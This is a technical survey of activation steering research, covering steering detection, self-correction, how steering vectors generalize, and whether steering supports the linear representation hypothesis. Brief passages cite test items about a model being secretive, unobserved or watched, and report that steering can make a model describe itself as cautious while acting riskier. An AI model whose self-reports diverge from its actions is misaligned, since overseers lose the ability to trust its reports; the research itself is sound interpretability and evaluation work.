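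Training a model to detect steering vectors doesn't help it resist them. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when a vector had been injected. The best model detected 95.5% of injections for new concepts and named the concept in 71.2%, with no false reports. In the fine-tuned Gemma model, the changes caused by different vectors turned toward one shared direction over the later layers. Yet vectors that pushed for wrong answers succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often in the fine-tuned models than in the originals. One reason is that strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the fine-tuned ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

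### Correcting course while steered

A steered model sometimes goes off topic and then returns to the question unprompted. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models with SAE features unrelated to the prompt. They asked one of them, Llama-3.3-70B, how to calculate probabilities while steering it toward body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability, though with a stray reference to optics. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses, compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models. None of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering.

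The model doesn't need to detect the vector to restart. Reading its own off-topic text is enough to trigger the correction, and the vector mostly hinders it. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering. About 95% of its attempts succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

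The recovery after a restart is harder to explain, because the vector is still applied at every token. The researchers measured how well the steered model stayed on topic. It scored 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage and 54.5 after its own correction. Relevant text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger cue than an ordinary passage, or from an internal process that counteracts the vector.

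The team also found 26 features whose activity differed depending on whether an answer matched its question. Setting them to zero reduced the share of responses with a successful correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing comparable random features did not reduce it. A prompt telling the model to get back on track if it strayed raised the rate to 14.8%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

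## How well steering vectors generalize

Steering vectors can generalize in four separate ways, and a vector that succeeds in one can fail in another. Suppose a researcher makes a politeness vector from a few hundred example requests. The vector should at least make the model politer on new requests of the same kind. It may also have to work under a different prompt, such as a company's instruction to be blunt. Other developers will want to know whether the method works on their own models. Finally, a vector made from descriptions of polite people should make the model's replies politer, not just change how the model describes its manners.

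### New inputs of the same kind

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined individual inputs, whereas earlier papers had reported averages. Their results made later researchers much more cautious. They applied contrastive activation addition, which computes a vector as the difference of means over paired answers, to 40 datasets. Most of these came from a collection of model-written questions about personality, beliefs and safety, with 1,000 questions per behavior. One question is whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", with "Yes" and "No" randomly assigned to options A and B. They computed each vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer and tested on the rest. Their main models were Llama 2 chat with 7 billion weights and Qwen 1.5 chat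 with 14 billion.

For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that shows the behavior and subtracted its score for the other answer. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the differences. Its slope is their measure of steerability. For example, if the difference is −4 at a strength of −1, rises to −1 without steering and reaches 2 at a strength of 1, the slope is 3. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

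The slopes varied widely for every behavior, and on several datasets nearly half of them were negative. On some datasets, the slopes fell into two distinct clusters, which suggests that the vector was doing something other than strengthening the behavior.

The answer format partly explains why a vector can work on some inputs and backfire on others. Suppose a vector raises the score of the answer that shows the behavior by 0.5 relative to the other answer, but also raises "Yes" by 2 relative to "No". The answer that shows the behavior then gains 2.5 when it is "Yes" and loses 1.5 when it is "No". If the two cases are equally common, the average effect is 0.5, even though half of all inputs move the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind on many datasets, both toward one word and toward one option letter. "Yes" was usually easier to steer toward than "No", but the favored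 letter varied by dataset.

The biases appeared even though the training data was balanced so that each letter and word was the right answer equally often. Correcting the model's general preference for "Yes" wouldn't help either, because the bias affects how much steering changes the answer, not what the answer was before steering. The two biases accounted for much of the variation in steering's effect between inputs on some datasets, but on others most of it remained unexplained.

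Many behaviors hardly responded to steering. The researchers repeated the search for the best layer on the datasets where steering worked worst and almost always found the same layer, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the weak results. They suggest that the data may have been poor, that the model may not represent these behaviors as directions, or that the model may treat what people call one behavior as several.

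### Changed prompts and new subjects

Tan and colleagues also computed vectors under one prompt and applied them under another. For the dataset on whether the model thinks humans are watching it, they added a sentence such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." They put it either in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or before the user's question. In some tests, they computed the vector under a prompt that encouraged the behavior and applied it under one that discouraged it.

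Behaviors that could be steered well under the original prompt could mostly be steered well under the new ones. The rank correlation between steerability under the original and new prompts, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Behaviors that can't be steered under either prompt also raise the correlation, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that steering works under new prompts. On average, steering was weaker under the new prompts, especially in Qwen.

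Vectors also tended to transfer better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. The relationship was weak, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behavior and the success of the transfer. But it could still be a problem for developers, who mostly want to steer models toward behavior they don't already show.

A steering vector can work on subjects other than the one it was computed from. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used only mathematics problems to compute a vector for how confident a model says it is, then applied it to general knowledge, trivia and questions about common misconceptions. Stated confidence moved in the intended direction on all of these in three models, so the vector had captured more than mathematical notation.

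Results are more mixed for vectors that make a model acknowledge, in its written reasoning, a cue that influenced its answer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that vectors from every training dataset worked on one set of difficult science questions but transferred unevenly to other datasets. The effects were largest in a Gemma model and absent in a Qwen model, even though Qwen's vectors from different datasets pointed in moderately similar directions. In Gemma, one vector transferred even though it didn't point in the same direction as the others. Testing vectors on a new subject is therefore more reliable than comparing their directions.

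### Predicting which behaviors will steer

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) examined whether the activations used to make a vector can help predict when it will fail. They used the same Llama 2 model and 36 datasets from the same collection, with 250 pairs to make each vector and 500 questions to test it.

They first checked whether better training prompts would solve the problem. A prompt could include any combination of an answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five worked examples. The two prompts in a pair differ only if they include at least one of these, so there are seven combinations. All seven produced vectors that worked on average, and none was clearly best. About a third of test inputs moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Vectors from different prompt types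 often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, extends this analysis. When steering worked well on a dataset with one type of prompt, it usually worked well with the others too, but often on different inputs. Inputs that responded well with one particular type even tended to respond badly with several others. So the behavior being steered largely determined how many inputs went wrong, and the choice of vector affected which ones.

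The first warning sign is that the pairs' activation differences point in different directions. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between these differences and the steering vector. In the earlier politeness example, the differences were (2, 0) and (4, 4), and the vector was (3, 2). The cosines are 0.83 and 0.98, so the agreement is about 0.91. If the differences were instead (5, 1) and (−3, 1), the vector would be (1, 1), the cosines would be 0.83 and −0.45, and the agreement would be only 0.19. For texts like the second pair, this vector points partly away from the change that would make them polite.

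Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement was correlated with larger steering effects and fewer inputs moving the wrong way. Vector length partly explains the larger effects. Differences that point in different directions cancel when averaged, which makes the vector shorter and its push weaker at a steering strength of 1. In the thesis, the individual differences were about twice as long as the vector on the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long on the least steerable. But a shorter vector should make effects smaller without reversing them, so length doesn't explain the inputs that moved the wrong way.

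The second warning sign is overlap between the two classes of text. Braun measured how far each activation extends along the steering vector, then divided the gap between the class averages by the typical spread within a class. In the politeness example, the polite texts extend 3.1 and 5.8 along the vector, and the rude ones 1.4 and 0.3. The averages are 3.6 apart and the typical spread is about 1.06, so the separation is 3.4. The classes formed distinct groups on steerable datasets and overlapped heavily on the others. Separation and agreement were correlated, and both predicted whether steering worked.

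Neither sign proves that a vector will work. Adding instructions to the training prompts raised the agreement between pairs considerably, but the resulting vectors steered no better. This is likely because every pair then contained the same contrast in wording, which makes the differences similar whether or not they capture the behavior. Agreement is probably more useful for comparing behaviors under one type of prompt than for choosing the type of prompt.

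Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such predictors much more widely, on 38 datasets and six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative activations)

The total variance is the sum of the variances of all the entries. In the politeness example, the squared length of the vector is 13, and the polite and rude texts have total variances of 2 and 1, so the ratio is 13/(2 + 1), or about 4.3. Unlike the separation measure above, this ratio includes variation in every direction, including those at right angles to the vector.

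Across all combinations of model, dataset and layer, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was 0.74 when the researchers adjusted separately for dataset and for layer. Agreement predicted steerability nearly as well. A more elaborate measure, the number of dimensions that the activation differences occupy, was a weak predictor.

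Vector length matters here too, because it's the numerator of the ratio and also affects the slope that measures steerability. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the numerator and denominator separately on the personality datasets. The full ratio predicted steerability better than either one alone in most of the models, so length is only part of the explanation.

To find out why the signal-to-noise ratio works, they built artificial activations with a known target direction. Each activation was the sum of that direction and a random selection of others, sometimes drawn from a set 100 times as large as the number of dimensions. The positive examples had more of the target direction on average, and the other directions were equally common in both classes. The researchers computed the difference of means from 400 pairs and measured its cosine similarity to the target. Over 6,000 runs, this similarity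 had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio was only weakly related to the number of other directions active at once, and not at all to how much the directions overlapped. They conclude that well-separated classes steer better because the difference of means is closer to the model's true direction.

The artificial test supports this conclusion less than the correlation suggests. The other directions were equally common in both classes, so the vector could miss the target only through random error from having a limited number of pairs. That error seems too small to explain failures in a real model, since vectors from 150 pairs in Braun's experiments usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those from 500. A real vector is more likely to miss because the two sets of texts also differ systematically in some other way, or because no single direction fits all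 the pairs. The test also assumes that the concept is a direction, and it has no later layers to respond to the vector. Still, the ratio is a quick check before steering that takes little compute, and it has worked on several families of models, at least for multiple-choice questions.

### Other models

To steer a second model, researchers can compute a new vector for it or reuse the first model's vector. Tan and colleagues computed new vectors and found that behaviors that were easy to steer in one of their two main models tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A small Gemma model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed similar patterns. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset.

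Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found much larger differences between models. They tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. One of the methods, DoLa, compares next-token probabilities from the last layer and an earlier one, and favors tokens whose probability has risen between them. It clearly improved truthfulness scores for only two of ten models, the original Llama and Pythia, but this isn't evidence about steering vectors because DoLa doesn't edit activations.

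The other two methods do edit activations. Both are meant to capture a task, such as giving the opposite of a word or the capital of a country, from a prompt with worked examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream. A task vector is a whole activation from the prompt with examples, and it replaces the model's activation on a new prompt. Either vector should let the model do the task without examples. The table shows how often, across all combinations of model and task, the vectors recovered a given share of the same model's accuracy with five examples.

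| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

These figures are optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues chose the best settings for each model and task after trying many layers, numbers of heads and steering strengths. Even so, function vectors reached less than half the target accuracy in almost a quarter of the model-task combinations. Translating out of English was especially difficult in many models. The original work on function vectors rested on the assumption that a handful of heads carry a task, but in one Mistral model, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and accuracy kept improving up to 512. Chat training tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors. Da Silva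 and colleagues compared the models' sizes, architectures and training, but found no general explanation for the differences.

This is compatible with Tan's result. A high rank correlation means that behaviors that are easier to steer in one model tend to be easier to steer in another, but the same method can still have a much larger effect in one model than in the other. The two teams also studied different things, and a personality trait and a translation task may depend on different parts of a model. A good result on one model is a reason to try the method on another, but the developer still has to test it there.

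Steering vectors are easiest to transfer between models with a common origin. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* reports that confidence vectors from base models also shift the stated confidence of their instruction-tuned versions. Between unrelated models, the entries of the activation vectors don't correspond, and the number of entries often differs, so a researcher first needs a map from one model's activations to the other's.

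*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) learned such maps between two sizes of Gemma 2. Some language-steering vectors lost almost all their effect when transferred. For Bulgarian and English, the smaller model was 31% accurate with its own vector and 1% accurate with one transferred from the larger model. For Czech and English, the figures were 42% and 2%. Transfer generally worked better for languages common in training data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a more restricted map, a rotation. It fits the rotation to the vectors of concepts that two models share and tests it on concepts left out of the fit. Because a rotation preserves the angles between vectors, it can succeed only if both models arrange their concepts in much the same way.

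### What a model says about itself and what it does

Most of these tests ask a model to choose between statements about itself. In the earlier work on Llama 2, a vector's effect on multiple-choice answers poorly predicted its effect on free text. A vector's effect on how a model describes itself could be an even worse predictor of its effect on how the model acts.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between self-reported risk-taking and behavior in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They measured behavior with two games. In one, the model decides how many cards to turn over, winning more with each card but risking a loss. In the other, it decides how far to pump up a balloon that may burst. They measured self-report with two questionnaires, one about general personality and one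 about risky activities. Earlier comparisons had relied on prompts, so a mismatch could have come from differences in wording between the game and the questionnaire. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues instead added the same vector at the same strength in both settings.

The vectors were made in nine ways, from four kinds of material. The table gives the median effect for each kind of material, measured against the typical effect of random vectors. An effect had to exceed 3.5 to count.

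| Source of the vector | Effect on behavior | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |

Vectors built from descriptions and personality profiles changed the model's self-reports in 31 of 40 tests but its behavior in none of 40, even at higher steering strengths. Vectors built by comparing situations in which the model chose to take more or less risk changed its behavior in all 16 tests but had little effect on its self-reports in questionnaires.

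Steering vectors derived from instructions may capture more than the intended behavior. For example, "Flip as many cards as possible" also tells the model to pick a large number. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions for quantities, task wording and answer format from these vectors, only 32% of their effect on behavior remained, and it was no longer distinguishable from the effects of random vectors. Vectors derived from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect.

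The directions that changed behavior were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-report. Removing one group's directions from the other group's vectors left those vectors with 92 to 102% of their original effect. This is good evidence that the models have no single "risk" direction that controls both.

The vectors that changed behavior were also narrow. A vector from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it can't represent a general willingness to take risks. There may be no such trait. People's willingness to take risks also varies a lot between areas of life, and someone who gambles may still drive carefully.

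The two groups of directions are nearly independent, so a researcher can combine them freely. Adding a behavior vector and a self-report vector together moved behavior and self-report the same way in 91% of cases. Reversing the self-report vector moved them in opposite directions in 77% of cases, and in at least 69% for every model. A model steered this way can describe itself as cautious while taking more risks. The study covers only one trait and one-step decisions, and larger models may link behavior and self-report more closely. For models like these, a developer who checks a steering vector with a questionnaire could easily conclude that it works when it hasn't changed how the model acts.

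## Whether steering shows that concepts are encoded linearly

Researchers use the linear representation hypothesis to explain why steering works, and they also cite the success of steering as evidence for the hypothesis. This can easily become circular, so it matters exactly what the hypothesis claims and how much of it a working vector supports. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many papers assume the hypothesis to justify probes, SAEs or steering vectors but don't test it. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* makes the same point about steering research.

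### Reading, changing and adding concepts

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three claims that researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Applied to gender, the first claim is that the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman". The second is that a linear probe can read gender from an activation. The third is that adding a suitable vector to the activation changes the gender of the output without changing other concepts.

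Hewitt quotes two more claims from Chris Olah of Anthropic. Concepts combine by addition, and the length of a concept's vector gives its intensity, or the model's confidence that the concept is present. Taken together, these claims say that an activation has the form

h = b + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

Here b is the average activation, each d is the fixed direction of one concept, and each s is how strongly the text expresses that concept. If formality has the direction (1, 0) and anger has (0, 1), a formal complaint might be at b + (2, 1) and an equally formal but angrier one at b + (2, 3). Adding (0, 1) to the activation should make any text angrier by the same amount.

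Lee and colleagues' survey credits Smith (2024) with distinguishing a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature a model uses is represented as a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, but the weak form is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always accept a counterexample as one of the features that models represent in another way.

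Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing one claim at a time, for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. An experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a small GPT model trained on Othello game records shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. The two features carry the same information if you know whose turn it is, but color depends on the product of ownership and turn, which a weighted sum of the two can't reproduce. A researcher who had tested only for color might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

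Whether a relation between facts is encoded linearly also varies. According to the survey, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that two models encoded the relation between a country and its capital roughly linearly, but not the relation between a company and its chief executive. The encoding tended to be linear when the two names often occurred together in the training data.

### The causal inner product

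If concepts are directions, it is natural to ask whether two of them are at right angles, since pushing along one would then leave the other alone. But the angle between two concepts can depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Park and colleagues show this for the last step of a language model, which computes the probability of a next token y after a text x as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the token's vector in the unembedding. Suppose we double the first entry of every γ and halve the first entry of every λ. All the dot products stay the same, so the model predicts exactly what it did before. The concept directions among the γ vectors, however, now meet at a different angle:

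| | Original coordinates | Stretched coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Gender direction | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Language direction | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Cosine similarity | 0 | 0.6 |
| Causal inner product | 0 | 0 |

Park and colleagues propose a replacement for the dot product, the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary freely of each other are always at right angles. Gender and language qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. "English to French" and "English to Russian" don't, because a word can't become both French and Russian. The formula they use is

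⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b

where C is the covariance matrix of the γ vectors, which records how much their entries vary and how they vary together. If the two entries were uncorrelated with a variance of 1 before the stretch, their variances are now 4 and 1. The inner product of the stretched directions is (2×2)/4 + (1×−1)/1 = 0, as it was before.

The same matrix converts a direction for reading a concept into one for changing it. For gender, C⁻¹ times (2, 1) is (0.5, 1). Adding this to the final activation raises the gender score by 0.5×2 + 1×1 = 2 and changes the language score by 0.5×2 − 1×1 = 0. Adding the reading direction (2, 1) would raise the gender score by 5 but also the language score by 3. So even if both concepts are perfectly linear, the vector used to read one of them can be the wrong one for steering.

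The formula assumes that whether a randomly chosen word is French reveals almost nothing about its gender. Even with this assumption, the theory leaves one number undetermined for each dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for choosing. In a Llama 2 model, they found linear directions for concepts including gender, plurals, translation and the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a part and its whole.

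Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal. They represent a set of categories as a polytope, a flat-sided shape, with one corner per category, and tested this on more than 900 related concepts in Gemma and Llama 3. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles and polytopes in this work appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. This objection is serious because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. Finding nearly a right angle between the directions for gender and language is therefore weak evidence that the model represents them separately.

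*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of linear representation hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. Angles between concepts are meaningful if only rotated copies of a representation count as the same, but not if stretched copies count too. Even then, it still makes sense to ask whether two steps are parallel.

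### Why training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give two reasons why predicting the next token should lead to linear structure. In their simplified model, a context determines only some yes-or-no concepts, while the next token determines all of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the person is royal, but the person's gender stays undetermined until the next word, "king" or "queen".

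The first reason resembles the explanation for word-vector arithmetic. From the formula above, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If gender is independent of the other concepts, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" should be the same in every context that leaves gender open, and the log-odds of "woman" against "man" should have that same value. The steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" then have equal dot products with the vectors for all those contexts, so any difference between the two steps is orthogonal to those vectors.

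The other reason is more important because real concepts are rarely independent, and it concerns contexts that do settle gender. Let Δ be the step from a male word to its female counterpart, and let λ be the context's activation. Training pushes Δ·λ to be very large after a text that calls for a female word and very negative after one that calls for a male word. Suppose the two contexts have activations (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Each training step then adds a multiple of (1, 1) and a multiple of (1, −1) to Δ, and the multiple is larger for the context with the worse prediction. The second entry of Δ shrinks toward zero while the first keeps growing. The king-to-queen and man-to-woman steps therefore both end up pointing along (1, 0), wherever they start.

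Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified loss, with the contexts' activations held fixed, and confirm in simulations that linear structure appears. Their result depends on the training objective and not on the transformer architecture, which helps explain why so many models show linear structure. But their proof and Park's theory cover only the activation just before the unembedding, while steering usually takes place near the middle of a model. Lee and colleagues note in their survey that experiments also find the clearest linear structure near the middle, and they list the reason as an open problem.

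### Short pushes and long ones

The usual argument from steering to linear encoding has three steps, each of which can fail separately. First, adding a vector v to the model's activations makes its output polite, so the later layers must process v as a signal of politeness. Second, v must therefore be the direction in which the activations for ordinary polite texts differ from those for rude ones. Third, the model must therefore encode politeness as that direction.

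Steering with small pushes may not show that a concept is encoded linearly, because any smooth function is nearly linear over short distances. Suppose the later layers compute politeness as the square of an activation's first entry, x. For a text at x = 1, adding 0.01 to x raises politeness from 1 to 1.0201, and a straight line with the same slope predicts 1.02. Adding 2 raises politeness to 9, but the line predicts 5. For a text at x = −1, adding 0.01 lowers politeness. No single direction increases politeness for every text in this model, although a researcher who tried small pushes only on texts near x = 1 would appear to find one.

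Tan and colleagues use this point to separate local from global linearity. They argue that successful steering on inputs like the training data supports only the local claim, while the hypothesis says that one direction works everywhere. To support the global claim, a vector has to work far from the data that produced it. But failure there doesn't disprove global linearity. A model could encode a concept linearly while a researcher's data gave a poor estimate of its direction, or its linear concepts could be ones that people have no names for.

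Their own vectors mostly kept working under changed prompts, though less strongly. This modestly supports the global claim, since adding a sentence to a prompt is not a very large change. Calculus guarantees an approximately linear response only for very small changes to activations, and steering uses larger ones. Bigelow's finding that log-odds rose steadily with steering strength, but stopped doing so at high strengths, is therefore informative.

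The inputs that move the wrong way are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. If the later layers measure a behavior with one fixed linear detector w, adding v changes the score by w·v for every text, so it can't raise some scores and lower others. Either the vector also contains something else, such as a bias toward "Yes", or the model doesn't measure the behavior with one fixed detector. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the target behavior. But poor training data could produce the same failures, so a weak vector is not good evidence that a concept is encoded nonlinearly.

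### Many vectors, one behavior

A vector that works everywhere may not be the only one that does. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves this for small pushes, which change the output scores by roughly αJv, where J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to those scores. If some other vector n has Jn = 0, adding n to v leaves this change the same. In the earlier example, where politeness was the first entry plus three times the second, n could be any multiple of (3, −1). We therefore can't determine from behavior alone which of these vectors the model uses.

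They also tested this on a Llama and a Qwen model, with vectors for five traits such as formality and truthfulness. Adding a random vector of length 1, at right angles to the steering vector, changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered negligible. But random vectors usually have little effect, and a vector of length 1 may be small compared with the steering vector. In another test, difference-of-means vectors and principal components had similar effects on the scores, although their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. This test compared two steered outputs, so the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

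The more than 800 mutually perpendicular "write code" vectors are stronger evidence that a working vector isn't unique, but they don't rule out a single underlying direction. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared cosines between one direction and any set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 such vectors could each have a cosine of up to 0.035 with the same direction. Adding any of them would then also push along that direction, but the vector would need to be about 28 times as long as one pointing straight along it to push equally far.

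In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors with an independent estimate of a model's concepts, the features of an SAE. Shukla took vectors for 950 concepts, made by four methods at five layers of a small Gemma model, and used the SAE to break them down into features. If a vector encodes a concept, that concept's own feature should be prominent in the breakdown. It was among the top 20 features at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than expected by chance.

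That result counts against treating a steering vector as a representation of a concept, but the sparse autoencoder (SAE) may be partly responsible for it. An SAE learns to reconstruct whole activations, whereas a steering vector is often the difference between two activations. That difference can include a decrease in a feature, which an SAE can't represent directly because its feature activations can't be negative.

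### Pathways the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) identified another way for the inference to fail, now often called the patching illusion. They studied a form of activation patching that replaces only an activation's component along one direction with the component from another text. They showed that this can change the output to match the other text even when the direction does not carry the concept.

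Their argument uses a three-dimensional example in which a text with politeness x has the activation (x, 0, x), and the later layers compute politeness as twice the second entry plus the third. The third entry carries the concept. The first follows politeness but has no effect on the output, and the second affects the output but is always zero in real text. A rude text has the activation (1, 0, 1) and a polite one has (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) replaces the rude text's component in that direction with the polite text's. This adds (2, 2, 0) to the rude text's activation, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2×2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the polite text, even though the third entry hasn't changed. The difference in the first entry determined the size of the patch, and the change to the second entry produced the new output.

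Makelov and colleagues found cases like this in real models, in tasks such as recalling facts and identifying who receives something in a sentence. They also described a case where earlier analysis of the circuit supported the direction they had patched, and they didn't conclude that the method was useless.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in reply that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. They dispute how often the problem occurs and what to call it, but the arithmetic behind it still holds. An effect on the output therefore can't show by itself that a direction carries the concept in ordinary text.

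The example also shows an advantage of the difference of means, which here is (5, 0, 5) − (1, 0, 1) = (4, 0, 4). The useless first entry remains, but the second is zero because subtraction cancels any entry that is the same in all real texts. A gradient search would instead make the second entry twice as large as the third.

### One direction, four tasks

Hewitt tests Olah's two claims directly in two experiments, using common language models and ordinary steering goals. Both experiments use gradients to find vectors that make desired responses more likely, with a KL penalty to limit other changes to the model's predictions. One task was to answer with negative sentiment, as judged by another language model. Its training data includes requests such as one for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop.

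In the first experiment, Hewitt trained one direction together with four steering strengths. At each strength, the vector steered the model toward a different one of four tasks and not toward the other three. If the vector's length set the intensity of a behavior, a greater strength would have produced more of the same behavior.

In the second experiment, one vector steered the model toward one task, another steered it toward a second, and their sum steered it toward an unrelated third. If concepts combined by addition, the sum should have produced both original behaviors.

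Ordinary parts of a transformer can produce such effects. Let s be how far an activation extends along a direction. Three neurons in an MLP can compute

ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3) + ReLU(s − 4)

which is 1 at s = 3 and 0 at 2, 4 and every larger value. Three more neurons could respond only around s = 6 and trigger something else. For two directions, a neuron that computes ReLU(s₁ + s₂ − 1.5) stays off when one component is 1 and the other is 0, but turns on when both are 1. It could then suppress the first two behaviors and start a third.

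The model's rescaling step may also contribute. In the earlier example of an activation of length 10, perpendicular pushes of length 5, 10 and 50 turn it by about 27, 45 and 79 degrees. Rescaling removes most of the difference in length, so changing the strength of a push mostly changes the direction of the activation that later layers receive.

Hewitt accepts that additive steering and linear probes often work well, and that these experiments don't rule out some truly linear directions. The experiments refute the more general assumption that a model will treat every direction in its activations as one concept with an adjustable intensity. Hewitt trained the vectors specifically to behave otherwise, so the results don't show how often this happens by accident.

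### Whether optimized vectors count

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural. The hypothesis describes how a model represents concepts in ordinary text, and gradient descent may have found directions that ordinary text never uses. Hewitt anticipates this objection but sees no reason to consider a difference of means or an SAE feature more natural. Optimized vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text, and averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too. Hewitt argues that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition avoids the counterexamples.

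The argument from performance is weak because the vector that best changes the output can differ from the one the model uses, as the patching example shows. The request for a definition is fair. Hewitt cites a post by Africa (2026), which argues that difference-of-means vectors should work, in part because they are natural. Hewitt sees some merit in this intuition but replies that optimized vectors can steer considerably better, and doubts that adding a difference of means is necessarily a natural intervention.

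EleutherAI, an AI research group, made the case for difference of means more precise by showing that neutralizing the difference-of-means direction is both necessary and sufficient to erase everything a linear probe could learn about a yes-or-no concept. Once the average activations with and without the concept are equal, no linear probe can predict the concept better than one that ignores the activation. EleutherAI also argues that edits along this direction are optimal in the worst case.

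A simple version of that argument assumes that the later layers read the concept with some unknown linear detector w, which gives polite texts a higher average score than rude ones. If v is the polite mean minus the rude mean, then w·v is positive, so adding v raises the score for every such w. No other direction has this guarantee. For example, if v = (3, 2) and w = (−1, 2), polite texts score 1 higher on average than rude ones. Adding v raises the score by 1, but adding (1, 0) lowers it by 1, even though (1, 0) also points from rude toward polite.

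This singles out the difference of means without relying on taste, but it doesn't fully answer Hewitt, because it assumes that the later layers read the concept linearly, which is the point in dispute.

A more direct test would measure how far activations extend along a vector in ordinary text. If they never reach the strengths at which Hewitt's vector changes tasks, the experiments show that the model is nonlinear outside its normal range of activations. The hypothesis could then still hold for ordinary text, but it would be of little help to someone who steers, because steering often pushes activations outside that range on purpose.

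### Circles and spirals

Some concepts have a structure that a single direction can't capture. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. They also edited activations and found that models use such circles to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday.

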